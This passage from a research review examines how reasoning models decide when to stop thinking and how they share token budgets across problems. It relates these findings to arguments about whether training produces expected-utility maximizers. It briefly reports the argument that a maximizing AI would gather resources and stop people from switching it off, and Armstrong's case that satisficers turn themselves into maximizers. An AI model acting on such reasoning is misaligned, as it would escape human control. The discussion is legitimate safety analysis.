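How well elimination works depends on the function. Suppose there are 16 variables, eight of them are 1 in a trial, and the output is 1. If the function is AND, both hidden variables must be among those eight, so 28 pairs remain and the model can rule out the other eight variables. If the function is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1, the pair must contain one of those eight variables and one of the other eight. That leaves 64 pairs, and the model can't rule out any variable.

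Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B on 3,000 of these puzzles, and used another language model to classify their strategies. The models mostly used permutation when there were few variables and switched towards elimination as the number grew. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models switched less and the Qwen models hardly at all. The models therefore responded to how useful elimination was likely to be as well as to the size of the puzzle, which is reasonable evidence that they adapt their method to the problem.

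Switching to elimination on larger puzzles is much weaker evidence that the models consider how much computation a strategy takes. Checking 120 pairs one by one leaves many opportunities for mistakes, so a system that optimized only for accuracy could also switch. Hu and colleagues don't compare the length or accuracy of the two strategies on the same puzzles, so their results don't show whether switching saved any tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen "instruct" model, which aren't dedicated reasoning models, switched too. All four models may have learned from human-written solutions that people use elimination on larger puzzles. Hu and colleagues also mention that the models might reason at length because of limits on how much they can keep track of, not because they deliberately allocate effort.

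A model can also choose a good strategy without stopping at the right time. For example, it could find the answer efficiently by elimination and then check it five times. The puzzle would make a good test of stopping, because a researcher can calculate the trial after which only one pair remains. Writing about later trials can't change the answer unless it corrects a mistake. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the models wrote after that point. They also didn't vary the penalty per token, which should change the puzzle size at which a maximizer switches strategies.

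### Longer failures in models, longer successes in people

De Varda and colleagues (2025) reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that, across seven kinds of task, models write more on the problems that take people longer. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the data from three of these tasks to see whether successful attempts at a problem take more or less time than failed attempts at the same problem.

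The models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The main task, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The models again tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30.

On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. When Wang analysed both groups together, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.50). On INTUIT, a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, the difference was −0.41.

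Wang's explanation is that people tend to give up when they expect little progress, while models keep searching. Records of people's edits to the grids partly support this. Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up quickly and others worked hard without success. The models' failed attempts at H-ARC contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of the same length.

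The third task, a test of relational reasoning called Cortes, doesn't fit this pattern. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. But when Wang analysed them together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed attempts were again longer. This result isn't reliable, because its direction depends on the method of analysis and each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

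The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each problem. The finding that failed attempts are longer therefore means that the models that failed a problem wrote more, relative to their usual length, than the models that solved it. It doesn't show that a given model writes more when it is about to fail. The human data have a similar limitation because they don't identify which attempts came from the same person.

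Even with repeated attempts, finding that a model's failures are longer than its successes wouldn't show that it stops too late. An optimal policy can also take longer when it fails, because an attempt that is going badly may still be worth continuing. In the stock-prediction task, the optimal policy's longest attempts end with the weakest evidence, so they are more often wrong.

People and models may also have had different incentives to stop. A person who gives up on a puzzle saves time and effort, but training that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize a model for using more tokens. They could therefore stop at different times even if they estimated their chances of success equally well. Wang accepts that people and models may value the same progress differently, and that a policy that spends a long time on failed attempts could still solve more problems overall.

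In one of the published replies to de Varda and colleagues, Wang, Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the models' reasoning effort hardly changed their accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues answered that reasoning length is still linked to accuracy and to the complexity of problems. Both could be right, since a link across problems doesn't imply that reasoning longer on the same problem would help.

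Wang proposes an experiment to measure how a longer reasoning budget affects accuracy. A researcher would run the same model on the same problem many times, assign each run a token budget at random, and ask for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends. Random assignment would keep harder problems or less promising attempts from systematically getting longer budgets, so differences in accuracy would show the effect of the budget. If accuracy levelled off at 4,000 tokens while the model kept writing up to 10,000, the last 6,000 would not improve accuracy on average.

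This would improve on Wang's data, which come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and on Zhou, Ling and colleagues' curve, which averages over problems. But an average over runs can still hide good stopping decisions. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its runs with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and a higher limit makes no difference. If it stops at 4,000 tokens in the successful runs and continues to 10,000 in the others, it wastes tokens only in the failed runs. If it continues to 10,000 in all of them, it also fails to stop after solving the problem. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would also have to record where the model stopped on its own in each run, and start some of the randomized continuations from that point.

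## Do reasoning models share out a limited budget by value?

To judge whether a model stopped at the right time on a single problem, a researcher has to decide how much accuracy a token must add to be worth using. When several problems share one budget, the researcher doesn't have to choose this threshold. A token used on one problem is no longer available for the others, so it should add at least as much accuracy as it would have added on any of them.

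Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens for three problems worth one point each, and scores nothing on a problem unless it uses all the tokens listed for that problem in the second column.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Chance of a right answer | Expected points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Second | 400 | 90% | 0.23 |
| Third | 500 | 80% | 0.16 |

A model that works through them in order uses 900 tokens on the first problem and can't finish either of the others, so it averages 0.5 points. If it skips the first problem, it averages 1.7. The first problem would be worth attempting if it were alone, because the tokens would have no other use, or if it carried more than 3.4 points. The order of the problems on the page shouldn't affect which ones the model attempts.

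A model can do badly on this test because it misjudges how many tokens a problem will take or its chance of solving it. But the points are printed beside each problem, so if a model ignores them, bad predictions can't be the reason. This makes it fairly easy to check for sensitivity to the stakes, one of the signs of a maximizer described earlier.

### Exams with points for each question

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions. They told the models the points for each question and the total token budget, and asked for the highest possible score. The models could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The models gave their final answers in a separate step that used none of the budget. Fan and colleagues estimated the tokens spent on each question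 by splitting the reasoning wherever the model named a new question.

The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two rankings are unrelated. For the correlations with points, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. In the other rows, all questions were worth the same number of points, and Fan and colleagues adjusted for any chance link between difficulty and position.

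| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and as more questions shared the same budget, the later ones got less of it. In the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash used no tokens on 69% of the questions.

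With five questions, a model that can attempt nearly all of them has little reason to consider points. With 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only about 40%. If every question took the same number of tokens and a model chose the 40% that carried the most points, the correlation between tokens and points would be about 0.85. Real questions differ in length, which lowers that figure, but probably nowhere near as low as the observed 0.11. The 0.11 comes entirely from the smaller models, since the correlations for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the strongest of the seven, were −0.03 and 0.00.

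The falling correlation with difficulty is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues take it as a sign that models simply keep going once they have started a hard question. They argue that a model that planned ahead would respond to difficulty at least as strongly when tokens are scarce. But with few tokens, a good planner would give up hard questions first, as in the three-problem example, so an ideal allocation could show the same fall or even a negative correlation.

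### Did they pick the right questions?

Choosing questions under a token limit resembles the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items a bag can carry. A simple approximate solution is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight. To apply it, Fan and colleagues ran each model on every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question. They divided the question's points by the tokens the model used, or assigned zero if the answer was wrong.

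They then compared the questions a model had worked on in the exam with the same number of questions from the top of this ranking. In ten-question exams with random points, the two sets overlapped by 59%, exactly what chance would produce. The questions the model had worked on overlapped by 76% with those printed first. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

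This comparison sets a high standard, because the ranking uses results the models couldn't have seen. It also relies on one attempt per question, so some of the zeros reflect bad luck. An overlap no better than chance is still poor, because a model that could roughly tell short questions from long ones should have done better.

Changing the order of the same questions gives a more direct test. When the easiest questions carried the most points, the best plan was to answer them first, wherever they appeared. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro mostly followed the printed order, and on average they lost 16 to 19 percentage points of the total score when the hardest questions came first.

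The other five models mostly lost little or nothing from this change, and Qwen3-32B did respond to points. In exams with the hardest questions first, the correlation between its order of work and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions carried the most points, 0.26 when all questions carried the same, and −0.25 when easy questions carried the most. It tended to start further down the page when the valuable questions were there. This is an exception to the general finding, but it appeared where points and difficulty both favoured the same questions, and it was in the order of work, not in the number of tokens each question got.

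Fan and colleagues also tested a very simple plan that gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the two methods scored about the same, and with 20, the equal split was better for all seven models, by five points on average. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with each other, so poor allocation may not explain the whole difference.

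### Planning before solving

Perhaps the models could have planned, but nothing in the prompt led them to. When Fan and colleagues added to the prompt that questions might need different amounts of reasoning and that the model should plan its token use, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. But the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction led the models to spread their tokens more evenly, but not to direct them to the questions worth the most points. Telling the models that they could skip questions had a smaller effect on how many they worked on.

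In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested planning separately from solving. They first recorded whether each of 20 models solved each problem and how many tokens it used. They then showed each model about 30 of these problems, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on them in total. The model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. A score of 0 means the plan did as well as attempting the problems in random order, and 1 means it did as well as a plan based on full knowledge of the recorded results.

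The plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget was binding, and −0.60 when each problem's allotment was binding too. The second scoring rule is harsh, because if a problem had taken 2,000 tokens and the plan allotted 1,900, the model lost all 1,900 and earned nothing, even though it might have solved the problem within 1,900. The rule also did not apply to the random order that the plans were compared with. But when Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept a model's chosen problems and their order and divided the budget equally, they recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. The models' allotments were therefore worse than equal ones, which require no estimates of length. Switching on extended reasoning generally made models better at solving the problems but did not reliably improve their plans.

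### Contests scored against a model's own record

A low exam score can mean that a model allocates tokens badly or that it can't solve the questions. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing each model with its own results on single problems. They built 150 contests of six problems, divided equally among mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Every problem was worth one point, so the contests test whether a model puts its effort where it will produce right answers, but not whether it puts more effort into problems worth more points.

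The main results cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all released before August 2026. Stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with their thinking mode switched off. Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens or program runs each model used on a contest without a limit, then set the budget at 20% or 80% of that amount. In half of the tests, the model had no tools and the budget counted tokens. In the other half, it could run programs and the budget counted only those runs, not reasoning text, so these results are more about how models ration tool use than how they ration reasoning.

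To build the oracle, Wang and colleagues ran each model on each problem alone, five times at each of five limits, and recorded how often it succeeded. A program then considered all 46,656 ways of assigning one of these limits, or nothing, to each of the six problems. It kept the assignment with the highest expected score among those within the contest's budget.

The oracle's average was higher than the model's in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools, and equal in the other. Without tools, the oracle solved 1.16 more problems per contest than the model on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 2.34 of six mathematics problems at the lower budget, compared with 3.94 for its oracle.

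Long prompts don't seem to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than when the problem appeared alone, and the largest drop was 8.3 points. By comparison, 1.16 problems out of six is 19 percentage points. This check doesn't measure any confusion from working on several problems in one run.

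### Why models missed problems they could solve

The order of the problems mattered here too. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, but without tools, every model was still less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. At the lower budget, each model used between 21% and 53% of its output on the first problem, when an equal share would be 17%.

Ten annotators read the records of the runs with tools and assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle had selected but the model had missed. At the lower budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was using the budget on other problems, which accounted for 95% of Hy-3's misses and 66% of GPT-5.5's. At the higher budget, the most common cause for four models was starting a problem but stopping before submitting an answer. So the same model can use too much of a small budget on one problem and give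 up too early when it has a larger budget.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, which isn't among the six models in the main results, had ten actions for six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, repairing one error after another, and still got it wrong. It never attempted the other five, though it had solved four of them when given each separately with a limit of two actions. Each repair may have seemed worthwhile by itself, but the model never compared the next repair with starting another problem.

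### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The oracle has advantages no real policy could have. It uses the record of which problems the model solved alone, which the model itself would have to predict. Like the oracles for single problems, it also benefits from luck, because it can pick whichever limit within the budget happened to have the best recorded success rate.

Some of the published oracle scores also don't fit the method as described. The smallest limit for a single problem is 5% of what the model naturally uses on a contest, so a 20% budget is enough for at most four problems. But three of the 18 oracle averages for that budget without tools are above four, and the highest is 4.30.

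Very small budgets also distort the comparison. GPT-5.5 had the largest proportional gap in the results, 82%, on abstract puzzles. Its budget there was 36 tokens for all six problems, including its written answers, which is barely enough to write the answers down.

Wang and colleagues also report that at the higher budget without tools, dividing tokens equally beat some of the models' own allocations. They give the number as three of the six models in the abstract but name four in the results section. The comparison favors the equal split because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 25 recorded attempts was right and used no more than a sixth of the contest's budget. A problem that the model solves only 10% of the time would count as solved 93% of the time if all the attempts were short enough. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence about the equal split because they ran the models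 on their exams with the smaller budgets.

The best evidence that part of the gap is real comes from an experiment without hindsight, in which Wang and colleagues made three of the models take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. The oracle scored 4.90, 3.90 and 3.00 respectively. In mathematics and abstract puzzles, the rule helped in two of six cases and hurt in the other four. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is likely to help, whereas a brief attempt at a mathematics problem often does not.

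### Can training teach a model to ration?

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do this. Each of their tests contains a grade-school problem, a harder competition-style problem and one from AIME, with one token budget for all three. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples to predict, before each problem, whether a solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. If repeated attempts at a problem all failed, the example shows the model skipping it.
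2. The model then practises on whole tests with 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards it for each right answer whose length it predicted correctly.

In one test with 512 tokens, the trained model skipped an AIME geometry problem and correctly solved the two easier ones that followed. In another, it skipped the AIME problem, judged the next one to be short and got stuck checking one number after another. It ran out of tokens before reaching a problem that needed only simple addition.

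The table shows the average number of right answers out of three.

| Model | 512 tokens, easiest first | 512 tokens, hardest first | 4,096 tokens, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| After training | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

With a budget of 512 tokens, putting the hardest problem first lowered the model's score by 73% before training and by only 14% afterwards. The problems are the same in both orders, so this is good evidence that the model learned to save tokens for later problems. But after training it also got about half a problem more right with 4,096 tokens, where running out was much less of a concern. A good part of the improvement therefore comes from solving problems better or more briefly.

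Practice under a shared budget may matter more than predicting lengths. When Zhao and colleagues removed the predictions and rewarded only right answers, the model scored slightly higher at the budget it had trained with (1.19 versus 1.12, with the hardest problem first). At 512 tokens, an unfamiliar budget, it scored lower without the predictions (0.68 versus 0.93). The predictions seem to help mainly when the budget is tighter than the model is used to.

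During training, every problem was worth one point and the model had to take the problems in the order given, so nothing rewarded it for attempting a hard problem because that problem was worth more. Zhao and colleagues later rescored the same answers with three points for an AIME problem, two for the middle one and one for the easiest. The trained model still scored higher than the untrained one, but it had written its answers without seeing the new points.

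## What do deviations from the ideal show about maximization?

Some well-known arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous rest on the assumption that training produces maximizers. An agent that maximizes almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help it achieve more of that goal. Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* describes and rejects the usual argument for expecting maximizers. According to that argument, an agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory risks losing things for nothing. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. The argument's conclusion is that advanced agents will presumably avoid such losses, and so will behave as though they maximized expected utility.

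Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the first step. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theorems as deriving maximization from axioms about preferences, so anyone who doubts that AI systems will maximize can also doubt that they will satisfy the axioms. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected that coherence would prove little anyway, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can refer to every detail of what the agent does. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argues against Shah that coherence still creates a pressure towards pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes the middle position that advanced AI doesn't have to become coherent but faces some pressure to do so.

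The hopeful reply is that trained systems satisfice, or follow rules of thumb that happened to earn rewards. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model isn't an optimizer to begin with, and that almost no possible systems of this general kind optimize a fixed goal. They expect it to take considerable effort to make an AI act as an optimizer.

Halting data can help show how strongly training pushes a model towards maximization. A model decides many thousands of times whether to stop thinking, and researchers can measure what it gained or lost and sometimes set the penalty for thinking longer. Few other decisions allow this. If training pushed hard towards a maximum, a halting policy trained with a known penalty should end up close to the best policy for that penalty.

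### What would each deviation count against?

A system could be maximizing several different things:

- **Net utility:** what the answer is worth to the user, minus what the thinking costs the user.
- **Training reward:** whatever the developers' formula rewarded.
- **Some utility:** there is a stable utility and cost, possibly unknown to everyone, for which the system's behaviour is the best available.

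A deviation from the ideal halting policy can count against one of these and leave the others untouched.

| Deviation | Against maximizing net utility? | Against maximizing training reward? | Against maximizing any utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long thinking that training didn't penalize | Yes | No | No |
| Misjudged progress | Only with accurate beliefs | Only with accurate beliefs | No |
| A fixed standard that ignores cost and stakes | Yes | Only if training varied them | No |
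| Dependence on order | Yes | Only if training included such choices | Only a utility that ignores order |
| Choices that no cost function fits | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of utility tested |

Reasoning for too long is the most common deviation and the least informative about maximization. About half of the reasoning tokens in tests by Datta and colleagues came after the answer had last changed, and a perfect stopping rule would have saved 39% of the tokens in tests by Zhou, Rong and Lin. This is a loss for a user who pays for tokens, but a model rewarded only for right answers should continue whenever more reasoning might help at all. If a 2,000-token check corrects one answer in a thousand and makes no right answer wrong, it is worth doing if the reward doesn't penalize tokens. Once more reasoning can't change the answer, such a model has no reason to prefer stopping or continuing.

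Some training may have rewarded length. De Sabbata and colleagues note that reward models, the networks that score answers in training on human feedback, tend to give longer reasoning higher scores. A model that reasons longer than necessary because of this is maximizing its training reward fairly well.

### Misjudged progress

Stopping too early is more informative, especially if training included a penalty for computation and the model stops long before the penalty would justify it. The robot-control networks of Salla and Stepputtis stopped this early. While the robot held a cube, the gain from two more steps would have been about 20 times their penalty in training. The developers' choice of reward can't explain that gap, so training didn't find the maximum of its own objective.

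However, a maximizer with poor estimates could make the same mistake. If poor estimates cause the errors, thinking more about whether to stop should reduce them. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested language models on stopping problems in which the options included accepting, rejecting and continuing. The final action was optimal in 74 of 1,200 cases with thinking switched off and in 668 with it switched on. The first figure is only 6%, well below the rate expected from guessing among three actions, so the answers given without thinking probably repeated one kind of mistake. Many of the remaining errors may have mattered little, since continuing was at most 0.0031 worse than rejecting.

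Losses that cluster on particular problems also suggest bad estimates. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran a small model eight times on each of 367 problems and looked for attempts that reached a right answer early but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems produced 40% of these attempts. If the model were erratic, the losses should have been spread more evenly, so it seems to overrate the same wrong arguments each time.

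### A fixed standard

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% if a mistake loses one point and 90% if it loses nine. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied this penalty, λ, in the prompt and found that models kept answering even when a mistake lost far more points than a right answer earned. The share of questions they declined hardly changed with the penalty, according to a review of this work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence raised their scores. The models could therefore estimate their own accuracy usefully but didn't use those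 estimates to decide whether to answer, which is a different failure from misjudging progress.

Other tests in the same review gave mixed results. In one, frontier models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision separately from the question. In another test, GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when its instructions set a confidence threshold of only 10%.

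A fixed threshold isn't by itself evidence against maximizing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, was more likely to decline than to answer if its confidence was below 38.6%. By the formula above, an agent should use this threshold if it considers a wrong answer 0.63 times as bad as a right one is good. To rule out that explanation, one would have to show that the threshold stays the same when the penalty changes.

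Studies of how long models think at different stakes need similar care. In the exams set by Fan and colleagues, the correlation between tokens and points was never above 0.11 on average. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), language models divided tasks between people and AI, sometimes with a conflict between accuracy and people's enjoyment, and nine of ten models used relatively fewer reasoning tokens when the stakes were high. A maximizer might also think less in this case, because high stakes may have made the decision easier. If mistakes matter a great deal, accuracy plainly outweighs enjoyment, and further thought is unlikely to change the choice.

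A network that uses a fixed standard for halting may still be maximizing its training reward, depending on how it was trained. Weitzman's reservation value is fixed as long as the fee and the possible rewards stay the same, so a network trained at one penalty needs only a fixed standard. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting of two reasoning models hardly altered how much they wrote on arithmetic problems. The paper concludes that training had largely determined how the models divide their effort, which fits this explanation.

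Training that varies the penalty is a better test. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning with the required confidence stated in the prompt, but its decisions still did not depend on the stated confidence. In a second study, one model trained on many penalties changed its behavior only slightly as the penalty varied, while models trained on one penalty each did well when the penalty was high. A policy that used the stated penalty would have earned more reward, but training did not find it. This is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that training can produce a rule that is good enough but not the best.

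### Order, and choices that nothing can explain

The models that Fan and colleagues tested mostly worked through exam questions in the printed order, even when this lowered their scores. When the questions asked what short programs would output, the correlation between the printed order and the order of work was 0.99.

If utility depends only on the score and the tokens used, the only reason to prefer the printed order is that following it saves a little planning. A utility that also values working from top to bottom would fit the behaviour, but Shah warned against this kind of fix, which would make every possible behaviour count as maximizing. Most training, however, presents one problem at a time, so order may never have affected the reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on several problems with a shared budget, the loss from putting the hardest first fell from 73% to 14%.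 Much of the dependence on order therefore seems to come from a lack of practice.

The last kind of deviation, a violation of Caplin and Dean's two conditions, would be the most damaging because no utility and no cost of attention could explain the choices. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proved that Caplin and Dean's theorem is a special case of the older test for shoppers, so a violation would be the same kind of contradiction as a shopper's inconsistent purchases. None of the studies of halting in reasoning models tested for such a violation.

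The test is also easy to pass when the penalty is unknown. At a penalty of five points per 1,000 tokens, Ehab and colleagues' stopping policy for that penalty scored 9.1, while their policy for a penalty of ten would have scored 15.4. But if the second policy, which thinks for less time, also carries a hidden penalty of between about 6 and 21 points, each policy outscores the other at the token penalty it was meant for, and both look optimal.

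A description in terms of utility can still be useful for prediction. In their earlier study, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy fitted utilities and costs to image classifiers, and these could predict the accuracy of networks trained under new conditions with more than 94% accuracy. However, those networks don't decide how long to look at an image.

### Choosing computations and choosing actions

These deviations all concern how a system chooses its computations, whereas the arguments about danger concern how it chooses its actions. A system can choose its computations badly and still choose good actions. Classical chess programs wasted much of their search on lines that couldn't change the move, but they still searched hard for the best move and beat strong players. In one of Salla and Stepputtis's robot tasks, networks that always ran a single step chose better actions than the network that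 had learned when to stop, scoring 0.634 compared with 0.592.

Thinking for too long can bring an agent closer to the best action. In the stock-prediction task, at a cost of 0.02 per sample, the optimal policy is right 71% of the time. An agent that goes on far too long, taking hundreds of samples, is right almost 75% of the time. Its net payoff is lower than the optimal policy's once the cost of sampling is subtracted, but it would look like the stronger optimizer to anyone affected only by its predictions.

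An ideal halting policy is not reassuring, because it is a maximizer by definition. If the agent's utility function is badly chosen, good metareasoning lets it pursue that utility more efficiently. Poor halting is only weak evidence against the dangerous kind of maximization. It shows that training left one measurable part of the system's behaviour far from optimal, which makes it somewhat more likely that other parts are far from optimal too.

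### What happens when computation gets cheap?

A maximizer that pays for thinking can look restrained, because it often accepts an option well short of the best. The formula for Pandora's boxes shows how long this restraint lasts. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her reservation value is

*z* = 1 − √(2*c*),

where *c* is the fee for opening a box.

| Fee per box | Reservation value | Boxes opened on average | Total fees on average |
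|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.001 |

When the fee falls by a factor of 100, Pandora opens ten times as many boxes, pays a tenth as much in total, and accepts only rewards ten times closer to the maximum. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the fee.

If the possible values have no maximum, the reservation value rises without limit as the fee falls. Suppose the chance that a box holds more than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. The reservation value is then 1/*c*, so it rises from 50 to 5,000 when the fee falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. Such an agent would reject options it accepted when the fee for thinking was higher and keep looking for more extreme ones.

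A satisficer with a fixed level of 0.8 stops exactly when Pandora does at a fee of 0.02. If the fee fell, Pandora would raise its threshold, but the satisficer would still stop at 0.8. Moderate behaviour today is therefore reassuring about a future with lower fees for computation only if it comes from a fixed standard. That restraint would last because the standard doesn't change with the fee or the stakes, the same insensitivity that looks like a defect in the exam results.

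The argument has limits. Thinking also takes time, and delay may still do harm when computation is plentiful. An agent that compares a huge number of options using rough estimates also tends to pick one it has overestimated, so its actual results improve more slowly than its standard rises. Many tasks also leave little room for improvement. A perfect stopping rule added only about two points of accuracy in Zhou, Rong and Lin's tests, and no answer to a mathematics problem is better than the correct one. Plentiful computation matters most for open-ended goals, such as making money, where a more extreme option may always exist.

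### Do satisficers stay satisficers?

Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a fixed standard wouldn't last in an agent that can modify itself. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches some level. If the level is nine paperclips, being 90% sure of having made ten is enough. A paperclip maximizer in the same position would make at least as many paperclips in expectation, so turning itself into one is an easy way for the satisficer to reach its target.

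In a commenter's example, Sally needs an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she can meet her target only by changing how she will decide later.

Other commenters objected that a satisficer whose target is already within reach has no reason to change. They also pointed out that one can define a satisficer as an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it reaches its target and 0 otherwise. Such an agent gains nothing from paperclips beyond its target, but it already maximizes its probability of success and might check its work endlessly to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. Armstrong makes a similar point about an agent that obsessively counts its paperclips.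 The definition also affects halting, because an agent that maximizes its confidence has no reason to stop thinking when more thinking has no downside.

Today's halting policies don't rewrite themselves, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to them directly, but developers may produce the same result by replacing them. Ehab and colleagues' network beat a fixed confidence threshold by 6.5 percentage points at the same average number of tokens. A company that compares the two has a commercial reason to replace the threshold, which is a satisficing rule, with the network.

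The other main support for the maximizer side comes from stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively, answered more consistently when the same comparison appeared in a different form, and had fewer cycles like the one in the fruit example. A single utility function also fitted their choices better. A model could state these preferences and still act on something else. But the trend is in the direction Grace and AI Impacts expected, and it concerns the choice of outcomes, which matters more for danger than the choice of computations.

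### A hot mess

The strongest evidence for the hopeful side comes from Hägele and colleagues, who asked whether models fail in consistent ways. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a system's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. If a system competently pursued the wrong goal, its error would be mostly bias.

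They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. This is weak evidence about maximization, because models also tend to reason for longer on harder questions. Even the optimal policy in the stock-prediction task samples longest and predicts least consistently when a rise and a fall are almost equally likely.

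In a second comparison, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer half was clearly more incoherent. This result is harder to reconcile with a system that uses extra thought to move steadily towards an answer.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps reliably.

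Incoherence, however, is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a system gets closer to the maximum. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, total error falls by three quarters, from 0.20 to 0.05, while incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. A highly capable maximizer could make few errors and still be highly incoherent, if nearly all of those errors were random.

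Hägele and colleagues also say their results would stop being reassuring if the training objective were wrong. Part of the bias comes from the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability reduces the variance and the model's departure from its objective, but it doesn't correct the objective, so they worry that bias from a wrong objective would come to dominate. They couldn't observe this because their tasks had clear right answers.

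### Would training or outside schedulers remove the deviations?

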